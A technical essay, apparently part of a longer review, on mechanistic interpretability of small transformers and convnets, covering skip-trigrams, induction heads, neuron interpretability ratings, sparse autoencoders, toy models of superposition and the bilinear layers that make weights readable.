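Elhage and colleagues often saw such bugs in real heads. They considered the bugs acceptable given the correct predictions that came with them, but did not measure how much harm the bugs did. Two heads could avoid the error if one attended from "in" to promote "mind" and the other attended from "at" to promote "bay". However, a model soon has more skip-trigrams starting from the same token than it has heads, as *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a different remedy, a form of attention that scores three tokens together.

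### Readable does not mean short

Each head has fewer than 200,000 weights of its own, but its two tables have 2.5 billion entries each. A model with 12 heads and a direct path has 25 such tables. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database one knows how to query. They saw no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

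The table entries can also be misread. A head may have a zero for a skip-trigram because another head already produces the same effect, so a zero in one table is weak evidence that the model lacks that skip-trigram. Scores in the QK table are comparable only for the same current token, because adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the attention shares unchanged. A few heads respond mainly to position and attend to the previous token whatever it is, which a table of token pairs doesn't show.

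If the task is simple enough, a short description can replace the tables. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines small attention-only models trained to find the largest number in a list. In one of them, the strongest pattern in the QK table has a singular value, a measure of its strength, of about 7,800, and the next strongest has one of about 13. That first pattern gives larger numbers more attention. The OV table has large positive entries on its diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to. The model therefore finds the maximum by attending most to the largest number and copying it. No comparably short description exists for a model of general text, where each head handles thousands of unrelated words.

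### Why one layer is more than a set of skip-trigrams

The 2021 study's description of a one-layer model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams, readable directly from the weights, is not quite true. A head's attention shares add up to one, so when it attends more to one token it attends less to the others. An earlier token can therefore change the result without promoting any output, just by drawing attention away from another earlier token.

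Suppose the only texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the fourth letter from the first three. The third letter is always Q, so the fourth depends only on the first two. It is T after AC or BD, and F after AD or BC. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), the standard example of a rule that no weighted sum can represent.

A set of skip-trigrams is a weighted sum. Let *a* be the amount by which an earlier A, seen from Q, raises the score of T relative to F, and define *b*, *c* and *d* in the same way for the other letters. Let *q* be the contribution of Q itself. To get all four strings right, the model needs

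a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding the two in the second line gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0. These contradict each other, so no set of skip-trigrams can do the task.

One attention layer with two heads can do this. The table below shows how strongly each head attends from Q to each letter and what it then promotes.

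| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 promotes | Head 2 score | Head 2 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

In the string ADQF, head 1 gives practically no attention to A or Q, so nearly all of it goes to D, and the head promotes F. Head 2 attends only to A and promotes nothing. The model correctly answers F. In BDQT the heads switch roles. Head 1 attends to B, while head 2 attends to D and promotes T. The other two strings work the same way with C in place of D.

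Reading head 1's tables one entry at a time gives the skip-trigram "C ... Q then T", which is wrong for one of the two strings that contain C. The entry can be understood only together with the score for B. Patterns covering three earlier or current tokens at once would solve this task, but patterns of any fixed length fail on some similar tasks, because the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on every score in the context.

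Something similar could happen in a model of real text. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might be useless in computer code. It could have no effect there if it attended strongly to programming keywords and wrote nothing when it did. A list of its skip-trigrams would show the nouns but not this suppression, which a reader could infer only by knowing that programming keywords rarely appear in news articles. It is unclear whether trained models often do this. Some people have tried to measure how well bigrams and skip-trigrams approximate a trained one-layer language model, but reported only that the fit was fair rather than excellent.

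Olah accepted the example. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. In the 2021 study, "independent" skip-trigram models meant that the heads were independent of one another, not the skip-trigrams within a head. Olah compared the QK table to a list of how strongly various proteins bind to a target. The list is correct and useful, although a strongly binding protein can block a weaker one.

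Behind this exchange was a wider disagreement about whether to try to understand a network without looking at the data it runs on. The XOR example suggests not, since the meaning of one weight depends on which tokens occur together. Olah agreed that data helps, and pointed out that only someone who knows English can tell that "keep ... in bay" is a bug, because in the tables it is a skip-trigram like any other. But he worried more about explanations that hold on familiar text and fail elsewhere. A full list of binding strengths predicts what happens in an unusual mixture, whereas a list of which proteins block which in practice may not. The equations of the 2021 study keep this advantage because they are exact for any text, but they have to be applied to the whole context at once and can't be read from a table as rules that each hold separately.

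A commenter under *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argued that treating skip-trigrams as the natural units has also misled later work. Anthropic had built a toy model in which heads seemed to store more skip-trigrams than there was room for. According to the commenter, the researchers had failed to recognise the algorithm the heads were using. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, still describes superposition in attention layers as one of their team's research priorities.

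### A one-layer model that finds the indirect object

A trained model also uses interactions between heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, studied the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier researchers had found that several groups of heads do this in stages in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text. Adhikari reduced the task to a pattern in which the model sees two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and must give the name that appeared only once. Six names and two possible orders give 60 sequences.

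A one-layer model with a single head gave about 50% to each of the two names. It had learned that the answer was one of them but not which. With two heads, the model got every sequence right. Adhikari compared what the heads wrote with the vectors for the two names. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second head's to their difference:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 · correct

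The wrong name cancels. The division is imperfect because the second head's output also has a component along the sum. Training the same model without positional information reduced its accuracy to about 70%.

Adhikari presents this as more evidence that one attention layer can do what skip-trigrams can't. The task is impossible for skip-trigrams that ignore position, but if they can use position, a simple sum is enough. The sum gives a name one point for appearing in either of the first two places and subtracts two for appearing in the third. The name that appears once then has one point, the repeated name has minus one, and all the others have zero. The trained model does something more complicated, because its second head shifts its attention when the order of the names changes. The XOR strings are stronger evidence, because no such sum works for them even with positions. The model also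 trained on all 60 sequences, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it can handle new names. The experiment does show how compact a trained circuit can be when a model is trained on a single task.

### Two layers: building an induction head

In a two-layer model, the expansion of the scores has one term for the direct path, one for each of the 24 heads, and one for each of the 144 pairs in which a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. To find out how much these pairs matter, they recorded a trained model's attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and the pairs' contribution left out. The loss, which measures prediction error, hardly changed.

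The second layer's main advantage is in where its heads can attend. The first layer has already added information to the residual streams they compare, so a second-layer head can attend to a token based on what came before it. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for heads to combine. A first-layer head can affect the query a later head searches with (Q-composition), the keys it compares with that query (K-composition), or the values it copies (V-composition). In the two-layer model they studied, they found mainly K-composition, which produced induction heads.

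An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Suppose the text contains the name Dursley, split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and a later sentence has just reached "D" again:

| Position | Token | Copied in by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | – |
| 2 | urs | D |
| 3 | ley | urs |
| 4 | met | ley |
| 5 | D | met |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends one place back and copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now contains "urs" and also a record that "D" came before it.
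2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "D". It forms its keys from the copied tokens in the last column, so position 2 matches.
3. The head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the score of "urs".
4. If "urs" does come next, the same steps lead from position 6 to position 3 and promote "ley".

The score that position *i* gives to position *j* contains the term t_iᵀ W t_{j−1}, where W is a token-by-token table with large values for matching tokens. The first layer makes the shift from *j* to *j* − 1 possible. Without that layer, the head could only compare "D" with the other tokens themselves, and would attend to the earlier "D" instead of the "urs" that followed it.

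When an induction head finds no match, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect. Unlike a skip-trigram, the induction rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it is easy to test. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this account, because the matching and copying tables in every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had selected these heads only for the strength of their composition, so the eigenvalues could have been negative.

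*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks an even simpler two-layer model through training and describes its weights with 19 numbers. Three of these grew large, and the loss fell as they grew. These three carried out the steps in the worked example: linking each item to the one before, matching the query, and copying the result. Removing the other 16 made the induction head form slightly faster.

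### The mistake about the two-layer model

The original account of the two-layer model was partly wrong. To measure composition, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of two heads and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. A library they had written to speed this up reordered the multiplication, which is safe when computing eigenvalues but changes the measure they wanted. The altered measure happened to respond strongly to the pairing in an induction head and filter out most other kinds of composition, so the model looked simpler than it was. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not only the previous one. Olah has said that the team misunderstood these heads, which they had chosen as the simplest example of composition they could find.

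The correction affects how far anyone can trust a reading of weights. *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* examines a two-layer attention-only model with the same swapping test that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on Casper's convnet. By the test's measure, the simple explanation, that the head matches one previous token and copies, accounted for only 35% of the loss, while a somewhat more general version accounted for 89%. Olah saw this as a refinement, because his group had always expected some induction heads to match longer patterns, such as two tokens in a row. He argued that mistaking a floppy-ear detector for a golden-retriever detector means describing one feature badly, which is different from overlooking a second, unrelated feature. That seems a fair defence of the general mechanism, but a description that looked complete to people reading a tiny model's weights still left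 out most of what this test measured.

Two layers can work together through the second layer's queries and values, not only through its keys (K-composition). Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on the names task. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's query reduced accuracy by 100%, removing its contribution to the values reduced it by 93%, and removing its contribution to the keys reduced it by only 27%.

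### Induction heads in larger models

If induction heads occurred only in toy models, they would do little to explain why small transformers are readable and large ones are not. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, searched for them in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The number of layers and the MLPs prevented them from reading the larger models' heads from the weights as before, so they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. A head counts if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that following token's score.

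By this test, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, these models became much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability, called in-context learning, as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and then stayed there, while one-layer models showed no such jump. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on.

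Individual predictions changed as expected. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models got much better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Coincidence in time leaves other explanations open. Training might have reached the point where heads in different layers begin to combine in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each key became a trainable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's:

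k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Shifting the keys this way lets a head perform induction without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. A one-layer model has no heads in different layers to combine, so the shifted key seems to be what matters, at least in small models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, such an experiment gives evidence about how the ability arises. Removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage.

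Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads, more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly mattered, but how much was harder to determine because attention and MLP layers might produce in-context learning together. They didn't run these experiments on the full-scale models, and called their evidence there correlational.

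Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word in an earlier English sentence while the model produced French or German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "gray straw berry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads apply the same match-and-copy steps to meanings instead of exact tokens, but they could not confirm this from the weights.

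Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy at predicting artificial sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. When a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples, function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, may matter more. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads did more damage on these few-shot tasks than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads did more damage to predictions late in a text. Whether induction heads provide most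 in-context learning, as originally hypothesized, therefore depends partly on how one measures in-context learning.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on matching, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top head harmed copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer harmed it about as much or more. In Pythia-70m, the smallest of the eight, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP block. Induction is the best-understood mechanism in language models, yet even it seems to depend on neurons in models that have them.

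## Neurons in small language models and the effect of superposition

Adding an MLP layer to a one-layer attention-only transformer makes the model much harder to interpret, because path expansion doesn't work on the layer's nonlinear neurons. Researchers then have to work out what the neurons respond to, as in a convnet. The 2021 study left these layers out, and in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues still described a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

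### Blinded ratings at five model sizes

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rated neurons in language models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation, and had one to two minutes to find a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters were co-authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from.

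In the standard models, about 35% of neurons passed. The share hardly changed with size, and was 33% at 64 layers. With 60 neurons per model, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which could hide a modest trend. Still, the ratings show no sign that the smallest transformers are the clearest, as Nanda had found in models without neurons.

The share is also lower than in AlexNet, where Bau and colleagues' raters agreed with human descriptions of half to three quarters of the neurons. The size of the gap means little, because those raters were checking a description that someone else had written, which is probably easier than finding one in two minutes. But these results don't suggest that individual neurons are easier to interpret in language models than in vision models.

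The purpose of the ratings was to test a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which the researchers designed to discourage polysemantic neurons. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 0, the function passes the 4 through almost unchanged. If all four have an input of 1, it reduces each to ¼. It therefore preserves features that sit on a single neuron and shrinks features that spread over many. In models of up to 40 layers, it raised the share of interpretable neurons to about 60%. At 64 layers the share was 42%, nine points above the standard model, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in samples this small. Changing this one function affected the ratings more than increasing the number of parameters about 5,000 times,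 from 10 million to 50 billion.

On its own, SoLU also made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation step after it, which rescales the activations and so can restore features that SoLU has shrunk. They then sorted around a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the rescaling, weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This suggests that SoLU had hidden some features rather than moving them onto neurons of their own. The recovery in performance is also some evidence for superposition, since it came when the network could again spread features over several neurons.

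In a note added later, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations may share a theme that its weaker ones lack. If so, 35% is probably too high.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this bias. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To look for clearer units, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of all 512 neurons at once. An autoencoder of this kind computes

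f_i = ReLU( W_e (x − b) + c )_i

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where x is the list of neuron activations, f_i is the strength of feature *i*, and d_i is the direction that stands for it. W_e, *b*, *c* and the directions are all learned. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, so that only a few features are active at a time. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons.

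An annotator then scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. Scores were higher when the annotator's explanation was confident, specific and consistent with the examples. These examples came from the full range of activation levels. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. This small language model contained clear features, but they were hard to identify by examining individual neurons.

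Although it is hard to tell when a typical neuron fires, its effect on the output is easy to read in a one-layer model, where it can only add to the scores of possible next tokens. Apart from layer normalisation, multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding table gives the exact amount it adds to each token's score, just as an OV table does for an attention head. In a one-layer SoLU model, for example, a neuron active on base64 text (which encodes data as seemingly random letters and digits) raised the scores of odd mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words.

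Bricken and colleagues also found that superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, each is followed by a different token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. Image classifiers usually use the same cross-entropy loss, so this calculation gives no obvious reason for neurons to be more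 polysemantic in language models.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* brings together older studies of neurons in both fields, and their results are also mixed. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that each neuron in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues later measured this more systematically by rotating AlexNet's activations, and found that single neurons were easier to interpret.

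### Why rare features share space

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the conditions for superposition take the form of a chain of inequalities. The features active at any moment are far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons are far fewer than all the features the network might need. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to find out when training produces this arrangement. It has to squeeze *n* features through *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover them:

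h = W x

x′ = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The input *x* lists the strength of every feature. The column *W_i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the smaller space, *b* holds a learned constant for each feature, and *I_i* is the feature's importance. The ReLU makes it possible for the network to store more than *m* features. Without it, the best solution is to keep the *m* most important features and drop the rest.

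The case of five features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose all five are equally important, and each is independently present with probability *p*, at strength 1. (In the original network, strengths varied randomly between 0 and 1.) We can compare three layouts.

When the network represents two features at right angles, it recovers both perfectly and drops the other three. The best prediction for a dropped feature is its average value, *p*, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so the total loss is 3p(1 − p).

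Four features share the two dimensions as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When only one feature in a pair is present, the other's value is −1, which the ReLU correctly changes to zero. When both are present, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both, for an error of 2. This happens in each pair with probability p². Ignoring the fifth feature adds p(1 − p), so the total loss is p(1 − p) + 4p².

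In a pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart. With vectors of length one, a feature that is present alone reads 1, its two neighbours read cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two read cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Setting each constant to −0.447 and lengthening the vectors until their squared length is 1.447 can remove the 0.31. The feature itself then reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours read 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The network therefore recovers a single feature exactly, and errors arise only when two or more are present. The total squared error is 0.4 when two neighbours are present and 2.2 when two features that aren't neighbours are present. There are five pairs of each kind, so for small *p* the loss is about 13*p*².

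| Chance that each feature is present | Loss, two features stored | Loss, two opposite pairs | Loss, pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Ignoring a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to *p*, the probability that the feature appears. Interference adds a loss proportional to *p*², because two features have to appear together. As features become rarer, the loss from interference falls faster, so representing more of them becomes worthwhile. Opposite pairs give a lower loss than two separate features once *p* drops below one third, and a pentagon gives the lowest loss below about 13%. The trained network moved through the same three layouts as its features became sparser.

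This network's two dimensions are not neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network could handle only 20 features if they didn't share neurons. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to one feature. At 10% a few neurons responded to more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one main feature with large weights and several minor ones with small weights. Such a neuron would seem to respond to only one feature if someone checked only its strongest activations.

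Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limit a network to at most 1 / (p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, up to a constant factor, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Making features a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, raises this limit about fiftyfold. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) showed that changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also changed the degree of superposition in toy networks.

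The toy model may explain why the blinded ratings stayed level as language models grew. When far more features are available than a network can store, doubling its dimensions doubles the number of features it learns, so they remain just as crowded. Language contains so many names, phrases and facts that this may hold even for very large models. If a set of images has fewer useful features, a larger classifier could give more of them a neuron each, which would fit Olah's ranking. Nobody has counted the features needed for either task, so this remains a guess.

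### Where language neurons are least clear

If features share neurons because they are rare, polysemantic neurons should be most common where a network represents its rarest features. In InceptionV1, the share of neurons that are polysemantic rises with depth, and a floppy ear, which later layers detect, is certainly less common in photographs than an edge. In language models, Elhage and colleagues describe even the neurons in the first MLP layer as often extremely polysemantic. This layer seems to separate different uses of the same token, such as "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and each combination of token and language is very rare.

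*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect over 100 known features from the neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k* to see how widely each feature was spread. A feature may have its own neuron if a probe with one neuron detects it as well as a probe with many. In early layers, the paper found many features in superposition, including particular phrases of several tokens. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the language of a passage.

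On average, features were concentrated on fewer neurons in larger models. But some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into finer features, and many showed no clear trend. By this measure, larger language models are slightly easier to interpret, which matches the trend Olah reported for image classifiers and is the opposite of the one Nanda reported.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) tested how well a sparse sum of directions fitted the activations of several language models. The fit was much better than for control data, and the activations looked sparsest in the first and last layers. A one-layer transformer's only MLP layer is both first and last, so the model may have few of the middle-layer neurons that make larger models look clearer.

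### Testing whether language has sparser features

Olah says the features of language are much sparser than those of images. He has in mind features for particular people, restaurants or street crossings, many of which probably occur in fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to check this, because we can count how many dictionary features are active at once, a number known as L0. If feature *i* is active with probability p_i, the average L0 is the sum of the p_i, so dividing it by the size of the dictionary gives the average frequency of a feature.

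*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured L0, the number of active features, in the vision transformer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Between 300 and 700 features were active per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports more than 500 per patch against 12 to 74 per token, with the autoencoders explaining a comparable share of the variation in activations. These results give some support to Olah's view.

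However, patches and tokens are very different units. This version of CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens of text. At 500 features per patch, a picture has about 25,000 active features, and a full-length text has between 12,000 and 76,000. Joseph and colleagues make a similar adjustment and conclude that the two kinds of model may not differ so much. For superposition, the count per patch or token is more relevant, because features interfere only when they share a vector, and each patch or token has its own. But smaller patches might well have fewer active features, and then the gap would reflect how CLIP divides up images more than the nature of images.

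CLIP also has a special token that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. Joseph and colleagues found that this token was about as sparse as language in the early layers but much denser from around the sixth or seventh layer on, so sparsity can vary a lot within one vision model.

A more serious problem is that researchers partly choose L0 themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), autoencoders with a target of only 20 active features, which is within GPT-2's range, still explained 67% to 77% of the variance in four layers of a larger CLIP model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 mixes separate features together, and concluded that most commonly used language autoencoders have too low an L0. Correcting it would narrow the gap with vision. Averages can also mislead. *Dense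 SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some features of a language model were active on more than 10% of tokens, and argued that these are real properties of the model.

None of these studies measured Olah's rarest features, since a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too small to include a feature for every restaurant. They also compared only fairly large transformers with each other. Olah's claim is plausible and the measurements tend to support it, but nobody has tested it by applying the same method to small convnets and small language models.

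CLIP's features aren't common in absolute terms either. Its dictionary has 49,152 entries, so with 500 active at a time, the average feature is present in about 1% of patches. Features that rare produced many polysemantic neurons in the absolute-value experiment. Features also interfere with each other in small convnets. According to the summary in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hollard and colleagues found that narrow layers and certain activation functions made this interference worse in modern convnets with fewer than 1.5 million parameters.

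### Comparing like with like

The ratings are consistent with the idea that sparser features give language models messier neurons. But that would make small transformers harder to interpret than small convnets, and they have been easier, so superposition can't explain the difference. At most, it explains why the clarity disappeared when researchers turned to models with MLP layers.

The attention-only models also had superposition. They fitted about 50,000 token embeddings into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap. Researchers could still read the weights, because path expansion starts and ends with tokens.

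Small vision networks have had less attention from people who study circuits. Adam Jermyn and colleagues write on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that they first tried dictionary learning on very simple MNIST classifiers, because they expected these to be easier than language models. They knew of no mechanistic account of how even such simple networks recognise digits. The small convnet that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained only had to learn a two-class rule.

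| What people tried to understand | Image classifiers | Language transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in small models | No blinded ratings; Olah found MNIST networks with one hidden layer very hard | About 35% passed a quick test in a one-layer model; median score of 0 out of 14 in another |
| Neurons in larger models | Raters agreed with human descriptions for 49% and 76% of neurons in two layers of AlexNet | About 35% passed the quick test at up to 40 layers, and 33% at 64 |
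| Circuits in small models | A two-class digit rule, recovered and tested by intervention; charts of the main circuits for ten digits | Skip-trigrams and induction heads, read from the weights of models without MLP layers |
| Circuits in larger models | Curve detectors in InceptionV1, closely imitated with weights set by hand | Induction heads, identified by their behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters |

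## Architecture as an explanation

Researchers could read small language transformers only after removing their MLP layers, so architecture is an obvious possible explanation. The hypothesis is that an attention-only transformer is easy to interpret because its layers multiply out into tables whose rows and columns are labeled with input and output tokens. By the same hypothesis, a convnet is hard to interpret because it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its layers can't be multiplied together in this way.

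If this is right, the kind of data should matter little, and a text network with such functions should be unreadable. The one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons fits this prediction. It learned the same task from the same kind of data as the attention-only models, yet annotators could not interpret its typical neuron. An image network without such functions should also be readable, but ordinary convnets have them, so researchers had to build new networks to test this.

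### What a ReLU does to the tables

Two linear layers in a row are easy to combine, because multiplying their matrices gives a single table from the first layer's inputs to the second layer's outputs. A ReLU between them prevents this. Consider three neurons that feed one score:

score = Σ_h v_h · ReLU( w_h · x + b_h ), for h = 1, 2, 3

A neuron passes its sum through unchanged when it is on and contributes nothing when it is off. Three neurons have eight combinations of on and off. Within each combination, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, but the weights differ between combinations. For example, if a pixel has weights of 2, −1 and 3 into the three neurons, and the neurons have weights of 1, 4 and −1 into the score, then the pixel's weight in the score is 2 when only the first neuron is on and −5 when all three are on.

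| Neurons that are on | Effect of the pixel on the score, per unit of brightness |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | +2 |
| 2 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −7 |
| all three | −5 |

Brightening this pixel raises the score in one regime, lowers it in six and has no effect in the other. Three neurons can produce at most eight regimes. If the image had only two pixels, they could produce at most seven, because three straight lines divide a plane into no more than seven regions.

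Each additional neuron can double the number of possible on/off combinations. The last hidden layer of Casper's small convnet has 200 neurons, which allows about 10^60 combinations. The 60,000 MNIST training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. A person could limit their study to those, but the resulting explanation might fail on new images. In the convolutional layers, the same neuron can also be on in one corner of an image and off in another.

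### Attention has gates as well

Attention is nonlinear too, because of the softmax. But freezing the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did to test their two-layer model, makes the next-token scores a linear function of the tokens.

The same trick works on a ReLU network. Record which neurons are on, freeze them that way, and the three-neuron layer becomes

score = Σ_h v_h · g_h · ( w_h · x + b_h )

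where each gate g_h is 0 or 1. The attention share A_ij has the same place in the transformer's equation, except that it can take any value between 0 and 1. Both kinds of network are therefore linear once their gates are fixed, and the difference lies in what sets the gates.

In the first layer of a transformer, the score behind an attention gate depends on two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion pairs, which a computer can list and a person can look up individually. A ReLU gate in the first layer of a convnet depends on a whole patch of pixels. A grey 5-by-5 patch with 256 levels of brightness has about 10^60 possible values, which is too many to list. The gate is still fairly easy to describe, because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold and the weights form a picture. Gates in the second layer are harder to describe. If the first layer has 64 neurons, a 5-by-5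 filter in the second layer takes in 1,600 numbers, each of which has already passed through its own gate.

Attention gates start out much simpler than ReLU gates, but they also get harder to read with depth. Each token's share of attention depends on the scores of all the available tokens, which is how one attention layer can compute XOR. In a second attention layer, the scores also depend on the information the first layer moved between tokens.

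### Replacing the ReLU with a product

The most direct test keeps the images and removes the obstacle. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small image classifiers with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums instead of applying a function such as the ReLU:

g(x)_a = ( w_a · x )( v_a · x )

Many current language models have gated layers of nearly this form, except that one of the two sums first passes through a nonlinear function. Without that function the layers are bilinear, and in language models they still perform better than ordinary ReLU layers and almost as well as the best gated ones.

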